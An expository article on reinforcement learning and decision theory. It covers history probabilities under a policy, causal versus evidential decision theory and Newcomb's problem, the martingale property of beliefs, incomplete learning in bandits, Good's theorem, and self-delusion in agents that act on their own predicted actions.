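# Causal and evidential influence of a policy on an agent's own future observations

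## How does a policy give a history its probability?

An agent that acts repeatedly partly determines what it will observe. Someone who opens the curtains, for example, sees the street. This is causal influence on a later observation. A choice can also have evidential influence, by being evidence about facts it does not cause. A man who notices that he has switched on every lamp in the room has some evidence that his eyesight is getting worse, and so some evidence about what the optician will tell him next week, although the lamps do not affect his eyes. Philosophers of rational choice have argued for decades about whether an agent should count such evidence when it decides. The same question arises in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the rewards their actions bring. Stating the question precisely requires a way to compute the probability of a whole course of events,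 given how the agent behaves.

### Actions, observations and histories

The usual setup divides time into steps. At step t the agent takes an action, aₜ, and the environment returns an observation, eₜ, which includes any reward. Many papers call the observation a "percept", hence the letter e. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far: a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and the data it sends over a network, and whose observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors. The robot's history is everything it has sent and received.

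A policy, π, gives the probability of each possible action after every history. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each possible observation after every history and action. Both probabilities can depend on the entire history, not just the most recent step.

A policy specifies much more than a list of actions, because it also determines what the agent would do after observations that never come. With two possible actions, two possible observations and two steps, there are four lists of actions but eight deterministic policies, because a policy makes one choice at the start and one for each observation that might follow. With three steps, there are 128 deterministic policies.

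### The product formula

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. A history is a string of such events, so one can apply this rule again and again. For two steps the result is

P(a₁e₁a₂e₂ | π, μ) = π(a₁) · μ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

and for a history h of any length it is

P(h | π, μ) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · μ(eₜ | hₜ₋₁aₜ)

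where hₜ₋₁ is the history before step t and the product runs over all the steps. Leike uses this as the definition of a history's probability, and so do Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

The chain rule factors the probability of any sequence of events into conditional probabilities. The substantive assumption is that the policy alone supplies the action factors and the environment alone supplies the observation factors, so the observation factors stay the same if the agent switches to another policy.

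In a two-step example, each action and observation is either 0 or 1. After action 1, the observation is 1 with probability 0.9, and after action 0, it is 1 with probability 0.2, whatever happened earlier. Under policy A, the agent chooses its first action by flipping a fair coin, then repeats that action if it observes 1 and switches if it observes 0. Under policy B, the agent flips a fair coin for both actions. One possible history is 1,1,1,1, meaning action 1, observation 1, action 1, observation 1.

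| Event | Source of the factor | Under A | Under B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action 1 | policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Observation 1 | environment | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Action 1 again | policy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Observation 1 again | environment | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole history | product | 0.405 | 0.2025 |

The history is twice as probable under A. In the ratio of the two probabilities each 0.9 appears once above the line and once below, so both cancel, and what remains is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2. If the environment had returned observation 1 with chance 0.3 instead, the probabilities would be 0.045 and 0.0225, and the ratio would still be 2. The same happens for any history that has some chance under both policies:

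P(h | π, μ) / P(h | π′, μ) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) / π′(aₜ | hₜ₋₁)

So anyone who knows the two policies can compute this ratio without knowing anything about the environment. In *Policy Improvement for POMDPs using Normalized Importance Sampling*, Shelton (2013) splits a history's probability into an "effect of the world" and an "effect of the agent" and shows that the world's part cancels even when the world has an inner state the agent never sees.

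Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a practical use of the ratio called importance sampling, which uses histories recorded under policy B to estimate how well policy A would do. It multiplies each recorded history's return by that history's ratio and averages the results. The history 1,1,1,1 would count double. The method works only if B gives some chance to everything that A might do, and it quickly becomes unreliable as histories get longer. Over twenty steps, only about one in half a million of B's histories would contain no action that A rules out. Each of those would get a weight of about half a million, and the rest would get zero. Shelton divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of histories, which biases the estimate towards the policies that the agent actually ran but makes it vary far less.

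The policy still affects what the agent observes. Under both policies, the first observation has a 0.55 chance of being 1, since both start with a coin flip. Under B, the second observation also has a 0.55 chance of being 1. Under A, that chance is 0.83 if the first action was 1 and 0.76 if it was 0, which averages to 0.795. The environment's rule is the same in both cases, but the agent with policy A sees more 1s because it uses the first observation to choose the action that tends to produce them. Leike requires that an observation not depend on later actions, so two policies that agree up to some step give the same probabilities to everything up to that step.

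### Utility, and environments the agent does not know

A utility function, u, gives each history a number that measures how good it is. The expected utility of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities that the policy and the environment give to the histories:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · u(h)

with the sum over all complete histories. If utility is the number of 1s observed, then policy A has expected utility 0.55 + 0.795 = 1.345, policy B has 1.1, and the policy of always taking action 1 has 1.8, the highest possible here. In reinforcement learning the utility is usually a sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted so that the sum stays finite.

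With finitely many actions, observations and steps, some policy is always best. Over an infinite future, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a utility function under which the agent should certainly take action 1 at some point, but always does better by waiting one more step, so every policy can be improved on. The paper rules this out by requiring the utility function to be continuous.

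So far the agent has known its environment, which real agents rarely do. The standard treatment gives the agent a prior, ξ, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using probabilities here. They consider an agent offered contracts that each list a gain or loss for every possible outcome. The agent must accept or reject every contract, unless it is indifferent. It accepts a contract exactly when it would reject the reverse. It accepts sums and multiples of contracts it accepts. It takes any contract that cannot lose and refuses any that is certain to lose. They prove from these conditions that the outcomes can be assigned probabilities such that the agent accepts contracts with positive expected gain and rejects those with negative expected gain. The result extends to a finite sequence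 of decisions, because one can treat choosing a whole policy as a single choice.

The demanding condition is that the agent must judge every contract. Sunehag and Hutter note that an agent with a single task may need only rougher beliefs, such as that one pizza company is more likely than another to deliver on time.

Given a prior, the agent can predict its next observation by averaging over environments:

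P(e | h a, ξ) = Σ P(μ | h, ξ) · P(e | h a, μ)

with the sum over all environments μ. This average is the mixture environment. The weights P(μ | h, ξ) are the agent's updated beliefs. After each observation, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) set out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability which that environment gave to the observation, and divides by the probability which the mixture gave to it.

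Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the environment above and to one with the two chances swapped, where observation 1 follows action 1 with chance 0.2 and action 0 with chance 0.9. At the start, the mixture gives observation 1 a chance of 0.55 after either action. If the agent then takes action 1 and observes 1, the weight of the original environment rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), about 0.82, and the chance that another action 1 will bring another observation 1 rises to about 0.77. The mixture's predictions depend on past actions and observations, although neither component's do. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) prove in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* that the mixture is itself an environment, so the product formula and the cancelling ratio apply to it unchanged.

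In this example, only the observation changed the agent's beliefs. The policy factor for action 1 is the same in every environment, so it cancels in the update.

### Conditioning and intervening

An action can be evidence about what the agent will observe if a hidden state, a fact the agent does not see, bears on both the action and the observation. Handling such cases requires separating two operations that the ordinary phrase "the probability of this given that" does not distinguish.

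The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has an example in which someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. This is evidence that the next toss will also give heads, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Suppose the coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Before any toss, the chance of heads is 0.5. After one toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the next is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But if, instead of tossing the coin first, someone lays it on the table heads up, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 0.5, because the bias did not affect how the coin was placed.

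Updating on the toss is conditioning, which means learning that an event happened and taking into account what it suggests about its causes. Laying the coin down is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value carries no information about its usual causes. An intervention that sets the action to a is written do(a).

A causal graph makes this exact. It has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects, with no loops, and it assigns to each variable a probability given its direct causes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a graph with three nodes for a single decision. The hidden state s has an arrow to the action a and an arrow to the observation e, and the action has an arrow to the observation. The probability of all three together is

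P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

To intervene on the action, strike out the factor P(a | s), which describes how the hidden state normally affects what the agent does, and put the chosen action into the factor that remains. The two operations then give different predictions:

P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

Both formulas sum over the possible hidden states and differ only in how they weight each state s. One uses P(s | a), the probability the agent would assign to s on learning that it had done a, and the other uses P(s), the probability it already assigns. If the action is no evidence about the hidden state, the two weights are equal and so are the predictions.

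The intervention formula cannot be derived from the probabilities without the graph. If the arrow were reversed, so that the action caused s, and the correlation between them stayed the same, intervening on the action would shift the probability of s as much as conditioning on it does.

In evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, calculated using P(e | a). Causal decision theory uses P(e | do(a)) instead. Philosophers have formulated causal decision theory in several ways. Like the formula above, the versions by Brian Skyrms and David Lewis that the Stanford Encyclopedia presents weight facts outside the agent's influence by their present probabilities, even if the action being considered is evidence about them.

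Causal and evidential decision theory agree in most everyday decisions. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she should not study. Both theories reject this argument, because studying raises the chance of passing. A causal decision theorist can safely argue that an option is better in either case only when the options have no effect on which case holds.

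### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the theories disagree comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and predicted the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The predictor is usually right, the agent knows all this, and nobody can change the contents now.

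| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists conditions that most descriptions of Newcomb's problem leave implicit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and cares only about the money. The predictor is right with the same probability, R, about people who take one box and people who take two. Nothing else the agent knows changes R in its own case.

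That last condition is easy to break by accident. Neal criticizes a published story in which a philosophy student faces a predictor who has asked her only whether she is a philosophy student. Her classmates have just scoffed at someone for one-boxing. From this she can work out, before choosing, that her box is empty. Her choice therefore tells her nothing new, and the theories no longer conflict.

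In the terms of the previous formulas, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. Conditioning on one-boxing makes the probability that the box is full equal to R, and conditioning on two-boxing makes it 1 − R. Taking dollars as utility, the evidential calculation is

- one box: R × 1,000,000
- both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

With R = 0.9, this gives an expected $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so the evidential answer is to take one box. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

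For the causal calculation, let p be the agent's present probability that the box is full. The choice cannot affect the contents, so p is the same for both options:

- one box: p × 1,000,000
- both boxes: 1,000 + p × 1,000,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is. If p is 0.5, for example, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000. The causal answer is therefore to take both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

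One-boxers point out that people who take only one box tend to leave with $1 million. Two-boxers reply that the setup rewards irrational people, and that anyone facing the boxes would still have got $1,000 more by taking both. Neal, who favours two-boxing in every version feasible with present technology, writes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

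The structure is less unusual than the story. Everitt and colleagues argue that it requires only high enough stakes and some fact that the action is evidence about but does not cause. Their examples include employers who predict whether an employee will be trustworthy and parents who predict what their children intend.

### Why the agent cannot stand outside its environment

Leike calls the setup at the start of this section the dualistic model. The agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the agent only through observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not think the game is simulating him.

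Newcomb's problem does not fit into this model. The environment has to specify the probability of finding the million after each action. If that probability is 0.9 after taking one box and 0.1 after taking both, the model is identical to one in which leaving the $1,000 behind makes a million appear in the opaque box. If it is 0.5 in both cases, the model is identical to one in which the predictor tossed a coin. The first model leads to one-boxing and the second to two-boxing, but neither contains the correlation in dispute, between the choice and contents that the choice does not cause. Everitt and colleagues observe that one can make a dualistic model reproduce either theory's answer by choosing suitable numbers, but whoever chooses them has then already decided between the theories.

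The model lacks the factor P(a | s), the arrow from the hidden state to the action. Shelton's world also has a hidden state, but it affects the agent only through observations, so it cancels. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state and the action are correlated because both depend on what the agent is like, and the agent chooses without having observed the box's contents.

Treating a learning agent as outside its environment amounts to assuming that its policy and the environment are independent. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the prior makes this assumption, averaging over policies and environments gives essentially the usual mixture environment, in which actions are never evidence. If each hypothesis instead describes actions and observations together, taking an action raises the weight of the hypotheses that gave it higher probability, and this also changes the forecast of the next observation.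 Meulemans and colleagues call the first kind of agent decoupled and the second kind embedded, because it predicts its own actions and observations as parts of one world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that if an agent is part of its world and can reason about itself, other reasoners in that world, such as Newcomb's predictor, can reason about it too.

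## Can an agent choose what it will come to believe?

A policy affects which observations an agent will receive, and so what it will come to believe. If the agent updates by conditioning, and its policy neither affects the fact in question nor is evidence about it, then under any policy the average of the beliefs it might end up with is the belief it started with. The agent can choose how much it will learn, but it cannot choose a policy that, on average, moves it toward a belief it would like to hold.

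### The expected posterior equals the prior

Suppose an agent gives a claim a prior probability of 0.5 and can run a test that is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A positive result would raise the probability to 0.9, and a negative result would lower it to 0.1. Each of these posteriors (probabilities after the evidence) has a 0.5 chance, so their average is 0.5. If the test were right only 60% of the time, the posteriors would be 0.6 and 0.4, and their average would still be 0.5.

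The same holds for priors other than 0.5. With a prior of 0.2, the 90% test is positive with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the posterior is then 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. A negative result gives a posterior of 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. The negative result is much more likely but changes the belief much less, so the average posterior, weighted by probability, is still 0.2.

For the general case, let F be the fact, and let h run over the complete histories that might result from policy π:

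Σ P(h | π) · P(F | h, π) = Σ P(F and h | π) = P(F | π) = P(F)

The first equality follows from the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one complete history will occur, so the joint probabilities of F and each history sum to the probability of F. The third is the assumption that F is independent of the policy.

The same argument works from any point in a history, so the agent's current belief always equals the expected value of its next belief. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and Armstrong and colleagues use it to judge agents that learn what to value.

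An agent that favours one conclusion could try to reach it by stopping early. Suppose it runs the 60% test once, stops if the result is positive, and otherwise runs the test again. Half the time it stops after one positive, with a confidence of 0.6. With probability 0.24 it gets a negative and then a positive, and ends at 0.5. With probability 0.26 it gets two negatives and ends at about 0.31. It now has a 74% chance of finishing at least as confident as it began, compared with 50% for a single test, but its confidence falls further if both results are negative, and its average final confidence is still 0.5. However long the agent keeps testing, its chance of ever reaching 0.9 is at most 0.5 / 0.9, about 56%, because if the chance were higher, stopping at 0.9 would raise the average above 0.5.

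The average stays constant only from the agent's point of view. An onlooker who knows the claim is true would expect the 90% test to give an average posterior of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the 60% test to give 0.52. If the claim is false, the averages are 0.18 and 0.48. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, find the same pattern for a seller who does not know which of two demand curves is correct. Under any pricing policy, the seller's belief in the true curve never falls on average. So a policy affects how close to the truth the agent can expect to get, but the agent cannot use it to choose which way its belief will move.

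The agent also has to trust its future self to update properly. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in the prisoner's brain that will cause updates on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. With the prior of 0.2 and the 90% test, this prisoner should forecast an average posterior of about 0.52. An agent that could arrange such interference could choose its later beliefs, but only by preventing itself from updating properly on the evidence.

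### How the agent selected its data

The posterior in the proof, P(F | h, π), conditions on both the history and the policy. Given the full history, the policy makes no difference to the posterior, because its factors cancel in the update, just as the factor for a single action does. A reader of the full record therefore needs to know what the agent did, but not what it would have done if the results had been different. If the record contains a negative and then a positive from the 60% test, the posterior is 0.5 whether the agent planned to run two tests or to stop at the first positive.

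This fails if part of the history is missing. Suppose the agent runs the 60% test five times and reports only that it got a positive result. An observer who assumes the agent ran one test will raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.6. But five tests will produce at least one positive 99% of the time if the claim is true and 92% of the time if it is false, so the observer should raise the probability only to about 0.52. If the other four results were negative, an observer who saw all five would lower it to 0.23.

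The agent's actions may also depend on something that the record omits. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to every patient who looks strong and to no one else. Strong patients recover 80% of the time and weak patients 40%, with or without the drug. A record that leaves out strength will show 80% recovery with the drug and 40% without it. Strength is a hidden state for the reader of this record, and the doctor's policy factor depends on it, so the factor does not cancel when the reader averages over strong and weak patients. The doctor can see who is strong, and so can avoid mistaking the difference in recovery for an effect of the drug.

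### Beliefs that never get corrected

An individual agent can end up with a false belief and keep it even when the average is right. The simplest examples are bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, without necessarily knowing each arm's chance of giving a reward.

Suppose a risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.7 or 0.3, each equally likely, and otherwise gives 0. A safe arm always gives 0.5. The risky arm's expected reward is also 0.5 at first, so a short-sighted agent, which maximises only its next reward, is indifferent and may try it. If the arm fails, the probability that it is the good kind drops to 0.3, and the expected reward from another try is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The agent then switches to the safe arm and never tries the risky one again, because the safe arm's rewards give no information that could change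 its belief. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) points out that the same is true of any non-random rule that uses only the agent's current beliefs. Those beliefs stop changing after the switch, so the rule keeps choosing the safe arm.

If the first try succeeds, the agent carries on until failures outnumber successes. Counted from the first try, the chance that this ever happens is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%, for a good arm and 100% for a bad one. An agent that abandons a good arm loses an average of 0.2 per step from then on. The agent has a 2/7 chance of becoming ever surer that the arm is good and a 5/7 chance of getting stuck at a belief of 0.3. The average belief is therefore 2/7 + 0.3 × 5/7 = 0.5, as it must be. The belief of 0.3 is also well calibrated, because 30% of the agents stuck there have abandoned a good arm, although they will never find this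 out.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) uses the martingale property to put a lower bound on how often such failures occur. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a short-sighted agent expects arm 1 to be better than arm 2 by Δ. Its estimate of the difference can change as it learns, but the average of that estimate stays at Δ. The agent first tries arm 2 when the estimate has fallen to zero or below, and the estimate can never exceed 1. The average can therefore stay at Δ only if the agent has at least a Δ chance of never trying arm 2. With prior values of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, that chance is at least 10%.

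Banihashem and colleagues model customers who read every earlier review before choosing a product. Each customer buys once and has no reason to experiment for the benefit of the next. They find that a small fraction of optimists, who assume each product is as good as its reviews allow, can prevent most of the resulting loss. They also cite work in which short-sighted choice does well because customers differ enough to try different things anyway.

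Non-Bayesian agents can also get stuck. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the standard example of an agent that tries each of two arms once, then always plays the arm with the higher average past reward. If the better arm happens to return 0 on its first try and the worse arm returns 1, the agent plays the worse arm forever.

### Incomplete learning by agents that plan ahead

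A far-sighted agent includes what it would learn from an action in the action's value, so it gives up less easily. In the risky-arm example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values a reward 10% less for each step of delay. Its best policy is to give up on the arm when failures outnumber successes by two, which happens with 18% of good arms. With a discount factor of 0.99, the margin is four and the share of good arms abandoned falls to 3.4%. That share stays above zero for any discount factor below 1.

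Economists have studied this since Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), which considered a firm that does not know the demand for its product. Each price is like an arm of a bandit. Loginova and Taylor explain in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (2006) that such a firm should experiment with prices, but because experiments reduce its profit, it may never fully learn the demand under the best policy.

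Rothschild's firm chose from a finite list of prices, but Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that the problem can also arise when the firm can charge any price in a range. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a customer buys at price p with probability either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller does not know which. At a price of 1 both formulas give 0.5, so sales at that price are no evidence either way. A short-sighted seller that gives the second formula a probability of exactly 2/3 will charge 1, and its belief will never change. It earns 0.5 per customer, when it could earn 0.54 if the first formula is true or 0.53 if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that a short-sighted seller's prices can converge to such an uninformative price, and they give two modified policies whose total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the true formula, stays bounded however many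 customers arrive.

Whether an optimal policy leads the agent to the truth depends partly on the payoff function and on whether the agent discounts the future. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found that local properties of the payoff function, such as smoothness, are crucial to whether the agent eventually reaches the true maximum. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the optimal rule for certain bandits leads to complete learning when the agent does not discount the future.

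In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) obtain a much stronger negative result for an agent learning a straight line. Each period, the agent chooses a number x and observes α + βx plus random noise. It knows the relationship is linear and updates its beliefs about α and β correctly. In their advertising example, x describes how a firm reallocates its campaign, the observation is sales, and the cost is x²/2, so the best choice of x equals the slope β.

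Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm believes that α is 34 and β is 6. It chooses x = 6 and expects sales of 34 + 6 × 6 = 70. Actual sales average 10 + 10 × 6, which is also 70. Nothing surprises the firm, although choosing x = 10 would raise its average profit from 52 to 60.

To learn the slope, the firm would have to keep varying x. Once its beliefs are fairly precise, a small variation costs little but provides little information, and with any discount factor below 1, the value of further experiments eventually becomes too small to justify continuing. Kaji and colleagues prove that under every optimal policy the agent fails to learn the true line with probability one, provided its prior gives no weight to certain exceptional values of α and β. The agent can work this out in advance and should still follow the policy. The result assumes that all the data come from the agent's own choices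 in a stable world. Outside data or mandated experiments could change the conclusion.

### Good's theorem on free information

In all these cases information costs something. After one failure, a further try of the risky arm would cost the agent 0.08 of expected reward. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower expected utility. If k runs over the possible results of an observation and a over the available actions, the theorem is that

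Σ P(k) · maxₐ EU(a | k) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(k) · EU(a | k)

On the left, the agent looks first and then takes the best action for the result it got. On the right, it picks one action for all results, and because the posteriors average to the prior, the sum is the expected utility of acting now. An agent that looks can still do the same thing whatever it sees, so looking is never worse, and it is better if some possible result would change the agent's choice.

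Suppose the agent chooses once between the two arms and can first run a free test of whether the risky arm is good. With the 90% test, the risky arm is worth 0.66 after a positive result and 0.34 after a negative one. The agent therefore takes the risky arm after a positive result and the safe arm otherwise, which averages 0.58, compared with 0.5 without the test. With the 60% test the average is 0.52. If the safe arm paid 0.6, the 60% test would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose the safe arm after either result.

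Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces similar arguments back to a note that Frank Ramsey left unpublished and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

The proof needs several assumptions, and philosophers have found cases that violate each of them:

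- Looking must not change the value of the options. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first find out who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel.
- The agent must be certain that it will update by conditioning and then choose the best action. Skyrms mentions a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option.
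- The possible results must exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in sixty directions. A glance tells a person only that it is within one position of where it really is. If it points to 53, the person learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and so becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. If bets on odd and even each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, anyone who looks will buy the losing bet. This works only if people cannot tell exactly what their evidence is, since otherwise they could infer that the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow note that this is a matter of dispute.
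- The agent must have precise probabilities and maximise expected utility. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs. Ahmed and Salow make a similar point about agents that care about the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average.

The theorem also requires that the choice to look be independent of the facts that matter. The martingale proof made the same assumption about the policy.

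### When the choice of policy is evidence

Without that assumption, the proof still gives

Σ P(h | π) · P(F | h, π) = P(F | π)

but P(F | π) need no longer equal P(F). The expected posterior is then different under different policies, and the agent can choose between them.

This can happen because the policy affects the fact. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to check. It can also happen when the policy has no effect on the fact. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see if it is raining. A predictor has already filled the boxes according to whether it expected the agent to look. The agent is initially 50% confident that the predictor expected it to look.

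Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, both about agents who look and about those who do not. If the agent looks, its probability that the predictor expected it to look rises from 0.5 to 0.9, whatever the weather. If it does not look, that probability falls to 0.1. The agent can foresee both changes before it decides, and with suitable sums in the boxes a causal decision theorist would turn down the free look. But if someone else forced the agent to look, in a way the predictor could not anticipate, the act would be no evidence about the prediction, and the probability would stay at 0.5. In the notation for interventions, P(F | do(π)) = P(F) for both policies, while P(F | π) is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other.

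## Should an agent treat its own actions as evidence?

A program trained on records of an expert's work can learn to predict the expert's next action from the history so far. A simple way to turn this predictor into an agent is to have it carry out the actions it predicts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that this generally fails because the agent updates on its own actions as if the expert had chosen them. They conclude that an agent should treat its past actions as interventions and learn only from their effects. But Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents that are part of the world they predict should update on their actions too, which can give them a reason to cooperate with copies of themselves.

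### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. Both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Ortega and colleagues model this with a hidden state s (the number of the box with the prize), an action a (the number of the box opened) and an observation e (what is inside):

- P(s) = 1/2 for each arrangement
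- P(a | s) = 1 if a = s, and 0 otherwise
- e is the prize if a = s, and the frog otherwise

The model works well for someone who watches the expert without knowing s. At first the watcher thinks the expert is equally likely to open either box. When the expert opens box 1, the watcher correctly infers that the prize is there.

Now suppose an agent uses the same model to choose for itself, also without knowing s. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the agent flips a coin and opens box 1. If it conditions on this action, it gets

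P(s = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

and becomes certain that it will find the prize. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have been just as certain about box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. If the agent instead intervenes on its action, its belief about s stays the same, and

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

which is the right answer for someone who chose by flipping a coin.

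Once the agent has also seen what is in the box, the two posteriors are

- conditioning: P(s | a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a) / Z
- intervening: P(s | do(a), e) = P(s) · P(e | s, a) / Z′

where Z and Z′ are the constants that make the probabilities add up to one. Intervention removes the factor P(a | s), which is the chance that the expert would have taken this action in state s. If the agent finds a frog in box 1, the second formula correctly says that the prize is in box 2. The first gives zero divided by zero, because the expert in the model never finds a frog.

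Self-delusion leaves the agent's average belief unchanged. The agent becomes certain of box 1 half the time and of box 2 the other half, so its expected posterior still equals its prior of 1/2. The error is in its calibration, since it is always certain but right only half the time.

### Many steps and Thompson sampling

Over many steps, the agent has to intervene on every action it has taken. The rule for one intervention extends to any number, as Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues set out in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). The agent's belief about s then depends only on its prior and on how well each s predicts the observations. It should choose its next action with probability

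P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁…aₜ), e₁…eₜ) = Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | s, hₜ) · P(s | do(a₁…aₜ), e₁…eₜ)

with the sum over the possible hidden states. An easy way to do this is to draw one state at random from the agent's current beliefs, and then do what the expert would do if that state were the true one. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for bandit problems. Ortega and colleagues point out that here it follows from the causal argument, and does not have to be justified as a rule of thumb.

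Thompson sampling also shows why the action is not evidence. The agent opened box 1 because it happened to draw the guess "box 1", so its action reveals only that guess, which it already knew, and nothing about where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues compare the two updates on a bandit with five arms. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the agent starts with no idea which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and gets no reward.

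| | Chance that arm 3 is best | Chance of pulling arm 3 next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the failure, conditioning | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| After the failure, intervening | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The conditioning agent becomes more confident in an arm that has just failed. If arm 3 is the best arm, the expert is six times as likely to pull it, but the pull is only a third as likely to fail, so each failed pull doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm. After ten failures in a row, the agent would be almost sure that arm 3 was the best.

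In the paper's simulation, each agent played three runs of twenty pulls. The conditioning agent settled on a wrong arm in two of its runs, and in one of them pulled the same bad arm nineteen times. The intervening agent tried more arms at first, and in every run at least four of its last five pulls were of the best arm. Three runs each are too few to measure how often either agent fails, but the failures are what the formula predicts.

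According to Ortega and colleagues, the intervening agent's behaviour converges to the expert's under broad conditions. This is possible because the agent keeps experimenting. In the earlier example of a risky arm and a safe arm, a short-sighted agent permanently gave up on the risky arm after one failure. An agent using Thompson sampling would try it again with probability 0.3, because that is the probability it still assigns to the arm being good.

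Conditioning and intervening give the same answer if the agent can see everything the expert's choice depended on, because the action then gives no new information. They also agree if the expert's choices do not depend on the hidden state. If observations soon reveal the hidden state, the difference is brief. For example, if the expert opens the right box 90% of the time, a conditioning agent that opens a box blindly will expect the prize with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, but once it looks inside, it will know where the prize is under either update. The mistake is most harmful when observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot get better ones.

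### Conditioning on a goal

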